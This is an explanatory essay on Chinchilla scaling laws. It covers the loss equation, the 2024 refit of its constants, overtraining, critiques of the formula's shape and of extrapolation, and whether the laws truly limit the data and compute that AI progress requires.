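# Do Chinchilla-style scaling laws bound how much training data and compute capability progress needs?

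## What the Chinchilla result says and why it is read as a limit

The Chinchilla scaling law is an equation that uses a language model's size and the amount of text it is trained on to estimate how well the model will predict text. Researchers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, fitted the equation in 2022 to learn how to use a fixed amount of computing power. It is named after the model they built to test it. Forecasters of AI progress soon began applying the equation to future systems. If it gives the text and computation needed for each level of performance, it seems to show how much of each future systems will need. Since people have written only a limited amount of text, it also seems to imply that progress must slow or stop at some point. Researchers disagree about whether the equation can support such forecasts.

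### Tokens, parameters, compute and loss

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is the unit the model reads and predicts, a short word or a piece of a longer one, and averages about three quarters of an English word. The model's parameters are adjustable numbers that together determine these probabilities. The number of parameters, N, measures the model's size and is often in the billions. Training starts with the parameters set more or less at random. The training program then feeds the model real text, checks the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. Nearly all the models in this debate are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in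 2017.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A standard transformer uses about six operations per parameter for each training token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the corrections to the parameters, so C is roughly 6ND. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must therefore be trained on fewer tokens.

Loss is the average penalty for poor prediction, and lower is better. The penalty for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the penalty is 0.69; at one in ten it is 2.30, and at one in a hundred 4.61. Loss cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Nardo (2022) points out in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* that people write both "tomorrow is Monday" and "tomorrow is Tuesday".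 No amount of training will let a model predict with certainty which one comes next. The loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data is called irreducible loss, or E.

What scaling laws describe is the part above E, and they describe it with power laws. In a power law one quantity changes as a fixed power, the exponent, of another. Suppose that limited data adds 0.4 to the loss of a model that has read 100 billion tokens, and that this excess shrinks with an exponent of 0.3, which is close to the values DeepMind found. Ten times as many tokens then cut the excess in half:

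| Training tokens | Excess loss from limited data |
|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.4 |
| 1 trillion | 0.2 |
| 10 trillion | 0.1 |
| 100 trillion | 0.05 |

The first step takes 900 billion extra tokens and lowers the loss by 0.2, while the last takes 90 trillion and lowers it by only 0.05. Researchers usually plot such results on logarithmic axes, where a power law becomes a straight line and looks like steady progress. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* argues that this is misleading, because with exponents this small each further gain requires multiplying the resources used.

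### From very large models to balanced ones

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely followed laws of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss fell smoothly as model size, data and compute increased. They advised developers to train very large models on a fairly modest amount of text and to stop well before convergence, the point at which the loss no longer falls. They estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

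*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced Chinchilla, reopened the question. By then developers had followed the earlier advice for two years. Large models had gained parameters, but most were still trained on about 300 billion tokens. The sizes and token counts below come from the paper, and the last column divides one by the other.

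| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues asked which split between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss for a fixed training compute, the split now known as compute-optimal. They trained more than 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the answer in three ways. One was to train each size of model for four different lengths and note, at every level of compute, which run had the lowest loss so far. Another was to fix nine compute budgets and vary the model size within each. The losses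 then traced a valley: small models did badly because they were too small, large ones because the budget ran out before they had read enough, and the best size lay at the bottom. Finally, they fitted one equation to the final losses from all these runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the excess loss due to a limited number of parameters, and the third is the excess loss due to limited training data. A and B scale these terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink.

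The three methods roughly agreed. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, and the best number of training tokens as compute to the power 0.50, 0.51 or 0.54. So when the number of parameters doubles, the number of tokens should double too. With a hundred times as much compute, the model should be about ten times as large and trained on about ten times as many tokens. Under Kaplan's figures, it would be thirty times as large and trained on about three times as many tokens.

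Hoffmann and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the parameters and which developers normally lower toward the end of a run. Kaplan's team used a schedule of the same length for every model. A loss they read off partway through therefore came from a model whose learning rate was still high, and it was worse than the loss of a run planned to end there. This made short training look less effective than it is and helped tilt the result toward larger models. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of the gap to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. They left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into numbers the model can work with, and they experimented at small scale, where the omission matters most. A simulation of the Chinchilla study under those conditions gives exponents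 close to Kaplan's. Omitting these parameters at small scale could therefore explain most of the difference between Chinchilla's exponent on model size, 0.50, and Kaplan's, 0.73. Over a thousandfold rise in compute, an exponent of 0.50 implies 32 times as many tokens, while 0.73 implies about 6 times as many.

Nardo adds that the error was hard to find while developers trusted the law, because they had little reason to try training on more than 300 billion tokens.

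DeepMind then tested this prediction. Its largest model, Gopher, had taken 5.76 × 10²³ operations to train. Under the new analysis, the best use of that much compute was to train a model about a quarter of the size on more than four times as much text. DeepMind built that model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks, as well as GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG. It averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, which was more than seven percentage points above Gopher. Chinchilla also takes less compute to run because it is smaller.

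The team tested its prediction at a compute budget nearly two hundred times the largest one at which it had traced a valley in loss, and the extrapolation correctly predicted which direction to move. This result is much of the reason people trust the law at scales where nobody has checked it. But the test compared two ways of dividing the same compute between model size and training data, with nearly the same training method. Hoffmann and colleagues took most other choices, such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the network to reduce its errors) and the network's proportions, from earlier work and rules of thumb. They also had enough text that each run ended before using all of it.

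### The argument for a limit

The DeepMind paper itself concludes that larger, high-quality datasets will play a key part in any further scaling of language models. From there it is a short way to the argument that progress has a ceiling, which runs as follows:

1. The loss of a language model follows the fitted equation, including at scales nobody has tried.
2. Any given capability, say that of a competent research mathematician, requires a loss at or below some level.
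3. So any given capability requires an amount of training data and compute that one can calculate from the equation.
4. People have written a finite amount of usable text, and the largest training runs are approaching it.
5. So progress will stall when the text runs out, or each further step will become very costly.

This argument is persuasive largely because of the form of the equation. The equation adds a parameter term to a data term, so a surplus of one resource cannot remove the loss caused by a shortage of the other. A developer who has run out of text can keep adding parameters, which shrinks the parameter term toward zero but leaves the data term unchanged.

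*chinchilla's wild implications*, an essay nostalgebraist published on LessWrong in July 2022, made this clear to many readers. It applied the fitted equation to real models and compared the loss due to limited size with the loss due to limited data. For Gopher, limited size accounts for about 0.05 of the loss and limited data for about 0.25, so the developers who were racing to add parameters were working on the smaller problem. The equation predicts that even a model of unlimited size, if trained on only Gopher's 300 billion tokens, would have a slightly higher loss than Chinchilla with its 70 billion parameters. Nostalgebraist concluded that data, not size, was now the constraint on language models. The essay was more cautious about whether the supply of text was running out, because the published papers were too vague about how much existed, but it roughly estimated the total at 3.2 trillion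 tokens.

Nardo assumed that figure was a cap and calculated when training sets would reach it. If they kept growing at the rate of 2018 to 2022, they would reach 3.2 trillion tokens in May 2025. If developers switched to Chinchilla's advice, which calls for more text per unit of compute, they would get there in December 2023, and from then on all extra compute would have to go into parameters. Both dates have passed, and the cap was plainly too low. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, puts the training sets of the largest models at tens of trillions of words. The argument still stands, though, because a higher cap only delays the date. By the same group's figures, language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, and the largest public collections, before any filtering, are only about ten times the size of the largest training sets. At that rate, training sets would grow to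 the size of those collections in less than two years.

The best-known published version is *Will we run out of data?* (2022), by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. The paper compares projected growth in demand for data with the projected supply, and argues that public human-written text cannot sustain scaling beyond this decade. This claim is narrower than the fifth line above because it concerns scaling on only one kind of data. The paper also discusses ways around the shortage, including synthetic data, which is training text produced by a language model.

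### Enough for one recipe, or needed by any

Critics of the argument mostly accept the equation but object to the step from the first two lines to the third. The DeepMind team trained one family of transformers on one large collection of text and measured how loss changes with N and D when the rest of the training recipe, including the architecture, optimizer, data mixture and number of passes over the data, stays fixed. It follows that a developer who keeps to that recipe will need roughly the calculated amount. To conclude that the capability itself requires that amount, one must also assume that no other recipe could reach the same loss with much less, which the argument leaves unstated.

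If a car burns 8 liters of fuel per 100 kilometers, its owner's records will correctly predict that 40 liters is enough for a 500-kilometer trip. But another car might burn half as much and make the trip on 20. The owner's records can't rule this out, however accurate they are, because they cover only one car.

An amount of data or compute is sufficient for a goal if a known recipe reaches the goal with it, so one successful training run can show that an amount is sufficient. An amount is necessary if no possible recipe, including those nobody has thought of, could reach the goal with less. A fit to 400 runs of one recipe can't establish that, however good the fit, because the runs don't test other recipes.

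The critics can use the history of the Chinchilla result as an example of a compute requirement falling. Nardo estimates that Google spent about $12 million training a model with 540 billion parameters, and that it wasted some $9 million of this because the split between parameters and tokens was wrong. If that is right, the same performance needed only about a quarter of the compute, with no new hardware or architecture. It did need more text, however, so the data requirement did not fall.

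On data, the critics point to human learning. Jacob Cannell, in a comment under Nardo's report, wrote that the main lesson of Chinchilla was to be less confident that scaling laws hold generally. He argued that human brains show a learner can do better on the language tasks that matter with orders of magnitude less data. He also called the recipe itself far too wasteful of data to reach artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities. One can therefore believe that the equation marks a real barrier for current methods without believing that it limits AI in general.

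The commenters under Nardo's report disagreed about what that would mean for the pace of progress. Nardo compared language models to a marathon runner who has made good time to the halfway mark with her shoelaces untied. On this view, the flaw is a reason to expect a faster second half, because she may notice and tie them. A commenter called Paradiddle replied that everyone knows how to tie a shoelace, but nobody could say how to make a model learn from much less text, and that research programs can stagnate for long periods until someone has a new idea. Felix Hofstätter made the related point that progress may be harder to predict when it depends on new ideas than when it depends on buying more chips. Neither objection shows that an amount of text that is sufficient is also necessary. But if nobody finds a better recipe for twenty years, a developer who has run out of text will still be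 held back.

A more cautious position, which accepts part of the limit argument, is that the scaling laws may reflect a fundamental bound on what any learner can do with a given amount of data and compute. Different architectures produce loss curves of similar shape, even when one curve is well above another. This may be because the shape depends mostly on the text and only partly on the architecture. Some bound on data must exist, since no learner can recover a fact that the text neither contains nor implies. But the shape of a curve doesn't show how far it is above the bound, and nothing in these measurements shows that current architectures are close to it. They could follow a regular scaling law and still use far more data and compute than necessary.

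## How the equation turns compute into a data requirement, and how firm its numbers are

The argument for a limit depends on using the equation to convert a compute budget into a number of tokens, and on having constants accurate enough to do this for systems much larger than any in the original experiments. The conversion rule takes only a few lines of algebra to derive. The constants are less certain, and a fitting error distorted the values published in the 2022 paper.

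The equation is L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Hoffmann and colleagues derive its three terms by comparing an ideal predictor of text, the best transformer with N parameters, and the transformer that a real training run on D tokens produces. The data term, B/D^β, is the gap between the last two. This gap exists because training takes a limited number of steps and goes through the text once, so it depends on both the training method and the amount of text. For the kind of optimizer used, mathematical results allow an exponent of up to 0.5, at which four times as many tokens would halve the data term. The fitted exponent was 0.28, at which halving it takes about twelve times as many. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that future training approaches should try to raise the exponents, so they did not regard the fitted values as a limit on learning.

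### From a compute budget to a number of tokens

Suppose a developer has a fixed training compute budget C. Since C is about 6ND, choosing the model size N also fixes the number of training tokens D, at C/(6N). The factor of 6 is accurate enough for this purpose, because when Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in detail for six models, the totals were within about 10% of 6ND.

Now let the developer make the model 1% larger. The parameter term shrinks by about α percent of its value. But the budget now pays for 1% fewer tokens, so the data term grows by about β percent of its value. As long as the saving is greater than the cost, a larger model is better. The best size is the one at which they cancel:

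α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives the compute-optimal size, and the number of tokens follows from it:

N = G · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) · (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

Here G is a constant, equal to αA/(βB) raised to the power 1/(α+β). Dividing D by N gives the number of tokens per parameter:

D/N = (1/G²) · (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the exponent on C/6 is zero, so every compute-optimal model has the same number of tokens per parameter, whatever the compute budget. If α is somewhat larger than β, the ratio rises slowly with compute. At the printed values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, it rises by about 25% for each tenfold increase in the budget. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter depends on the coefficients A and B, which come from measurement rather than from the algebra.

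The printed values of the other constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Raising 280 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 7,800, and 406.4 divided by 7,800 is 0.052. Raising 300 billion to the power 0.28 gives about 1,635, and 410.7 divided by 1,635 is 0.251. The same steps give the table's values for Chinchilla.

| Model | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
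|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

At the optimum, the parameter and data terms are equal once each is multiplied by its exponent. For Gopher, these products are 0.018 for parameters and 0.070 for data, so a smaller model trained on more data would have reached a lower loss with the same compute. Chinchilla's products should be nearly equal, but they are 0.028 and 0.046, which implies that it too was much too large for its compute budget. This means either that DeepMind trained a model of the wrong size or that the equation's constants were wrong.

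### The replication

The paper itself contained a sign of trouble. Its three methods gave similar exponents, but the token counts they implied were far apart. These are the paper's estimates of the compute-optimal number of training tokens:

| Model size | From training curves | From valleys in the loss | From the fitted equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
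| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 26.5 trillion | 94.1 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 292 trillion | 1,426 trillion |

For a model with 10 trillion parameters, a forecaster using the equation would have calculated a data requirement more than six times the one from the training curves.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the discrepancy to the fitting procedure. They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a chart in the original Chinchilla paper. The position of each dot gave a run's model size and compute, and its color gave the loss to within about 0.01. Of the 245 runs they recovered, they excluded five with unusually high losses, all trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and fitted the same equation to the other 240.

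The fitting program searches for the constants that minimize the total mismatch between the equation and the runs. DeepMind's version averaged the mismatch over the runs instead of summing it, and the search stopped before it reached the best values. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the paper reported an 80% range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had fewer than 500. The paper also rounded the fitted β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

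| Constant | Printed in 2022 | Before rounding | 2024 refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's parameter term is 0.081 and its data term is 0.075, so the model is close to balanced. At Gopher's compute budget the optimum is about 18 tokens per parameter, in line with DeepMind's other two methods. Gopher's data term falls to 0.132 but is still more than twice its parameter term of 0.050, so DeepMind's main finding, that Gopher needed more text, still holds.

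The refit substantially changes the predictions for much larger datasets. Halving the data term takes about 12 times as many tokens at the printed β of 0.28, and fewer than 7 times as many at the refitted 0.37. At 300 trillion tokens, more than two hundred times Chinchilla's training set, the data term is 0.036 with the printed constants and 0.011 with the refit. For a developer who is short of text, this means that each additional token removes the data term faster, but also that more data has less loss to remove. The refit raises E by 0.12, so it counts as irreducible some of the loss that the original fit attributed to limited data.

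The change in E matters most for estimates of how much text a given loss requires, which the limit argument relies on. The next table shows the number of tokens in the compute-optimal run that reaches each loss, using DeepMind's unrounded constants and then the refitted ones.

| Target loss | Tokens, original constants | Tokens, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 3.2 trillion | 7.7 trillion |
| 1.85 | 8.5 trillion | 96 trillion |
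| 1.80 | 33 trillion | unreachable |

Both columns describe the same recipe and rest on largely the same runs. At a loss of 1.85, they differ by a factor of eleven. At 1.80, one column gives a training run within reach of today's developers, while the other puts the target below the irreducible loss, E. The second result is uncertain because 1.80 is less than one standard error below the refitted E.

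### Training past the optimum

The compute-optimal split considers only training. A developer also pays to run the model, and a standard transformer uses about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. If many people will use the model, it can be cheaper overall to train a smaller model for longer than is compute-optimal, which is called overtraining.

The equation predicts the loss for any division of a compute budget between model size and training data. The table applies it, with the refitted constants, to three divisions of Chinchilla's budget of about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

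| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 200 | 22 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.122 | 0.049 | 1.988 |
| 2,000 | 7 billion | 14 trillion | 0.182 | 0.032 | 2.031 |

Loss changes very little near the optimal ratio. With training compute held fixed, going from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter raises the loss by only 0.014, and the resulting model needs less than a third as much compute to run. With the constants printed in 2022, 200 even gives a slightly lower loss than 20. Going to 2,000 raises the loss more. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model has a loss of 2.031, which a balanced model with 29 billion parameters and about 585 billion tokens would reach with roughly a sixth of the training compute. But the balanced model would need four times as much compute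 to run, so the 7-billion-parameter model uses less compute in total once users have put about 11 trillion tokens through it.

The overtrained model uses 24 times as much text as the balanced one to reach the same loss. Developers who train on enormous amounts of text may therefore be doing so only because they want models that are cheap to run, so the amount they use doesn't show how much text the performance required.

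Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained relative to Chinchilla, which would mean around 2,000 tokens per parameter. They attribute this to the cost of running models, both for users and during reinforcement learning, in which a model must generate many attempts at a task. They offer no figures for this claim, and developers seldom publish the numbers needed to check it. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), by contrast, write in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that developers overtrain their small and medium-sized models on purpose but still often train the largest near the compute-optimal point. Meta's Llama 3 405B fits this description. It has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which by the 6ND rule implies about 39 tokens per parameter. The two accounts are compatible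 if "up to 100 times" refers to the smaller models that developers serve to large numbers of users.

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Samir Gadre and colleagues tested whether the loss stays predictable this far from the optimum. From runs that took 300 times less compute, they predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or about 640 tokens per parameter. So overtraining does not by itself make the loss unpredictable, at least at that scale.

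A developer who is short of text can do the opposite and train a larger model on fewer tokens. By the refitted equation, a model with 700 billion parameters would match Chinchilla's loss with about 390 billion tokens, 28% of what Chinchilla used, while using 2.8 times the compute. By the same equation, a model of any size would need at least 188 billion tokens to match that loss, because with fewer, the data term alone would exceed the excess loss that the target allows. The equation therefore sets a minimum for its own recipe, but it is less than a seventh of the compute-optimal amount. Forecasts that multiply a model's parameter count by 20 overstate how many tokens even this recipe needs when compute is plentiful. The calculation relies on the equation at less than one token per parameter, close to the region of the five runs that it could not fit.

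### Checks on the inputs and the method

The refit relies on data from the original runs, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the model sizes reported in the DeepMind paper don't match the architectures described there. It recalculated the number of parameters from the number and width of the layers, using a standard formula. The result differed from the reported size for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. A modified formula matched the reported size for 44 of the 50. Repeating the fit with the reported sizes and with those from each formula made almost no difference, as the constants stayed within their margins of error and the optimum stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

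They also deliberately altered the model sizes to see how much error the result could tolerate. If every size is wrong by the same percentage, the fitted value of A changes to compensate, and the optimal ratio shifts but stays constant as compute grows. Adding the same number of parameters to every model has a more serious effect, because it changes small models proportionally much more than large ones and so bends the curve used to estimate α. Within the range they tried, this moved α from 0.20 to 0.48 and made the optimal ratio vary with compute. Leaving out the embedding parameters is an error of roughly this kind, which is why it could mislead Kaplan's team so badly. The DeepMind result is robust to a plausible amount of miscounting, but the test is weaker evidence about the equation itself, since every version used the same formula and the same runs.

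The valley method also has problems. Many laboratories, including Meta and DeepSeek, have used it because it avoids fitting five constants at once. It estimates the bottom of each valley by fitting a parabola to the losses, but Czech and colleagues point out that the true curve is only approximately a parabola. When α and β differ, one side of the valley is steeper than the other, and the lowest point of the parabola misses the true minimum. The error is the same proportion at every budget, so it shifts the level of the estimates without changing the exponent.

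For noise-free data generated from DeepMind's printed equation, this bias is small: 0.3% if the model sizes range from half to twice the best size, and 4.1% if they range from a sixteenth to sixteen times. Errors were larger in real experiments. Czech and colleagues recovered the Llama 3 scaling data from a published chart and found that, at the scale of the 405-billion-parameter model, the parabola method gives a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the equation. Most of the gap came from compute budgets at which Meta's model sizes were not centered on the minimum, or at which the loss curve was too flat to locate it. When Czech and colleagues removed these budgets, the two methods nearly agreed.

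Training on 60% too many tokens wastes only about 6.5% of the compute, or $1.4 million by their estimate. Near the optimum, runs that use very different amounts of text reach almost the same loss. This helps developers, who waste little by missing the optimum, but it makes forecasting harder, because small errors in measuring the loss become large errors in the estimated data requirement.

### Whether the formula has the right shape

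The disputes so far concern the formula's constants. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, doubt the formula itself, which they say has no strong theoretical basis. They took the 240 recovered Chinchilla runs, hid a fifth of them at random, fitted the rest in several ways and checked the predictions for the hidden runs. A small neural network and a kernel method, which predicts each run from similar ones, had about half the average squared error of the Chinchilla formula. Fitting a separate curve to each model size reduced the squared error to about a sixth.

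This last comparison favors the separate curves because they have many more constants to adjust, as Barkeshli and colleagues acknowledge. The Chinchilla formula assumes one data exponent, β, at every model size, but the exponents fitted to the separate curves ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. Halving the data term takes ten times as many tokens at 0.3 and about three times as many at 0.6. The optimal split hardly changed, however. The best number of tokens grows as compute to the power 0.50 according to the neural network and 0.49 according to the formula. A researcher can evidently get the split right while being quite wrong about how fast data reduces the loss, and the limit argument depends on both.

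Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, locate the fault in the plus sign. If the loss is a parameter term plus a data term, then extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. They estimated from 404 runs by another team whether this is true, and found that it is not: in most of the range, larger models gain more from extra data. Their alternative raises the sum to a power k,

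L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

which turns back into the Chinchilla formula when k is 1.

Both formulas do well within the range of the experiments, though the Chinchilla formula's errors are concentrated in models with either very little or very much data for their size. When Videau and colleagues predicted the loss of models larger than those in the fit, the average error was 1.48% with the Chinchilla formula and 0.47% with the other formula. For training runs longer than those in the fit, the error fell from 1.98% to 0.88%. The evidence is mixed when the models were both larger and trained for longer than those in the fit. The error fell only from 2.46% to 2.31% on the 404-run set, but from 5.17% to 0.70% on a set of 134 runs that the researchers trained themselves. These last two comparisons used seven runs and three runs respectively, too few to settle much.

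A 5% error on a loss of 2 is 0.1, which is more than Chinchilla's whole data term in the refit. People also apply the equation most often in the corners. An overtrained model sits in one of them, and a developer who has run out of text and keeps adding parameters is moving toward the other.

The two formulas also imply different amounts of training text. According to Videau and colleagues, their optimal numbers of tokens per parameter diverge as compute grows and differ by a factor of 100 at frontier scale, which means a tenfold difference in training tokens for a fixed budget. In the new formula, as in Chinchilla's, the loss of an ever-larger model approaches a floor that depends only on the data. The existence of a limit on what this kind of training can achieve with a fixed amount of text, used once, seems not to depend on the formula's details, but the level of that limit does.

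### Extrapolating over several orders of magnitude

Even if the Chinchilla formula is exactly right, its constants have to be estimated from a limited range of experiments, and different constants can fit those experiments equally well. One fit may have a high irreducible loss and terms that shrink quickly with scale, while another has a lower irreducible loss and terms that shrink slowly. The two curves nearly coincide within the range of the experiments but diverge beyond it. DeepMind's constants and the 2024 refit differ in this way, though a fitting error caused part of that difference.

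Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how far such curves can diverge. They took four published sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data and the Llama 3 data, and fitted the formula to each in the usual way. They then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest compute in each set, holding tokens per parameter at 20. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the extreme fits by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. At a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, so the training data needed differs by a factor of roughly 4 to 12. These figures are lower bounds, because the search might have missed more extreme fits.

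Better fitting would remove part of this spread. The usual procedure searches from many starting points and keeps the best result, but a better one may exist. On the four sets, its mismatch was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible, so many other choices of constants could fit as well or better. To see what would remain after a perfect search, Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a method that rules out regions of possible constants and can prove that a fit is close to the best. They applied it to artificial data with a simpler, three-constant law. Two fits within 1% of the best possible mismatch still differed by a factor of about 75 in the compute they predicted for a given loss, again at 300 times the range of the data. Mlodozeniec and Frei didn't have enough compute to prove equally tight ranges for the full five-constant formula, so nobody yet knows how much of the spread in the real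 sets is unavoidable.

A forecast can still be accurate when a wide range of fits is admissible, because the researcher may happen to choose a good one. One of the four sets comes from a project whose report is titled *Scaling laws that extrapolate 300x past the fit*. But predicting how many tokens it will take to reach a particular loss is much more sensitive to E and β than predicting which way to move the split, which is what DeepMind did with Chinchilla.

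The limit argument also extrapolates further than 300-fold. The largest of the nine budgets at which DeepMind traced a valley was 3 × 10²¹ operations. Three hundred times that is 9 × 10²³, and Llama 3 405B took about forty times as much as that. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that straight-line extrapolation might fail at larger budgets. When they fitted the lower, middle and upper thirds of their best runs separately, the projections differed, and the bend in the trend suggested that the best models at large budgets would be even smaller than they had estimated. They left this for future work. Besiroglu and colleagues put the optimum between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter for budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, assuming that the formula still holds at that scale. For a budget of exactly 10²⁶, that range corresponds to between 8 and 26 trillion training tokens.

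## What changes when the architecture, the data or the optimizer changes

The constants in the Chinchilla equation describe one combination of architecture, data and optimizer. A better combination reaches the same loss with less data or compute. How much it saves, and whether the saving lasts as training runs grow, depends on which constants it changes.

A recipe with lower coefficients, A and B, cuts the excess loss by the same proportion at every scale. This saves compute by a constant multiplier. With a multiplier of 3, the recipe reaches any given loss with a third of the compute. Higher exponents, α and β, make the excess loss shrink faster as scale increases, so the multiplier grows with the size of the run. The irreducible loss, E, can change too, usually because the text has become easier or harder to predict.

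### Three recipes that look alike in a small test

Suppose a laboratory tests three new recipes with 10²⁰ operations each. Its old recipe follows the refitted Chinchilla equation and reaches a loss of 2.55 at that budget. All three new recipes reach 2.42, which the old one would need three times the compute to match. The first lowers A and B by 18%. The second raises α and β by 10%, with A and B set to give the same gain in this test. The third lowers E by 0.13. The table shows the compute-optimal run that each recipe needs to reach a loss of 2.42 and a loss of 1.88.

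| Recipe | Compute for 2.42 | Tokens for 2.42 | Compute for 1.88 | Tokens for 1.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 × 10²⁰ | 33 billion | 10²⁶ | 16 trillion |
| Lower A and B | 10²⁰ | 20 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9.6 trillion |
| Higher α and β | 10²⁰ | 20 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.5 trillion |
| Lower E | 10²⁰ | 20 billion | 1.8 × 10²³ | 0.75 trillion |

If the change lowered the coefficients, the saving is still threefold at the larger scale. If it raised the exponents, the saving grows to almost tenfold, and if it lowered E, to more than five hundredfold. The laboratory could not have told these three cases apart from the small test. The number of training tokens falls less than the compute does, because a compute-optimal developer also makes the model smaller. A threefold saving in compute cuts the training text by a factor of only 1.7.

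The last row is misleading if E fell because the new text is easier to predict. Legal boilerplate has a lower irreducible loss than poetry, but a model trained on boilerplate hasn't learned more. Published estimates of E for collections of web text range from about 1.7 to 2.0, a larger difference than the change in the example. Losses on two datasets are therefore not comparable, and researchers who want to know whether new data is better have to test the resulting models on something other than those datasets.

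### From recurrent networks to transformers

The best evidence for a change of exponent comes from the switch from recurrent networks to transformers. Most language models before transformers were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. The most successful kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory network). Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared LSTMs with transformers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They were looking for the source of the efficiency gains reported by Ho and colleagues (2024), who had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023.

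Gundlach and colleagues trained one-layer LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of up to 29 million on the same web text, with the same tokenizer, and tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. They tested a modern transformer and a 2017-style one, which used an older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law in compute to the remaining loss of the best runs.

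| Architecture | Exponent on compute | Cut in excess loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14% |
| 2017-style transformer | 0.089 | 19% |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 19% |

Switching from the LSTM to the transformer changed the exponent, while six years of refinements to the transformer hardly did. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. At these exponents, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Even the older transformer has a 352-fold advantage if the trend is extended to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the budget that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023.

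A scaling law fitted to one architecture therefore does not bound the compute that another needs. A forecaster in 2016 could have fitted an accurate law to LSTMs and calculated the compute needed to reach the loss of a 2023 model. That amount would have been enough for LSTMs, but several hundred times more than was actually needed.

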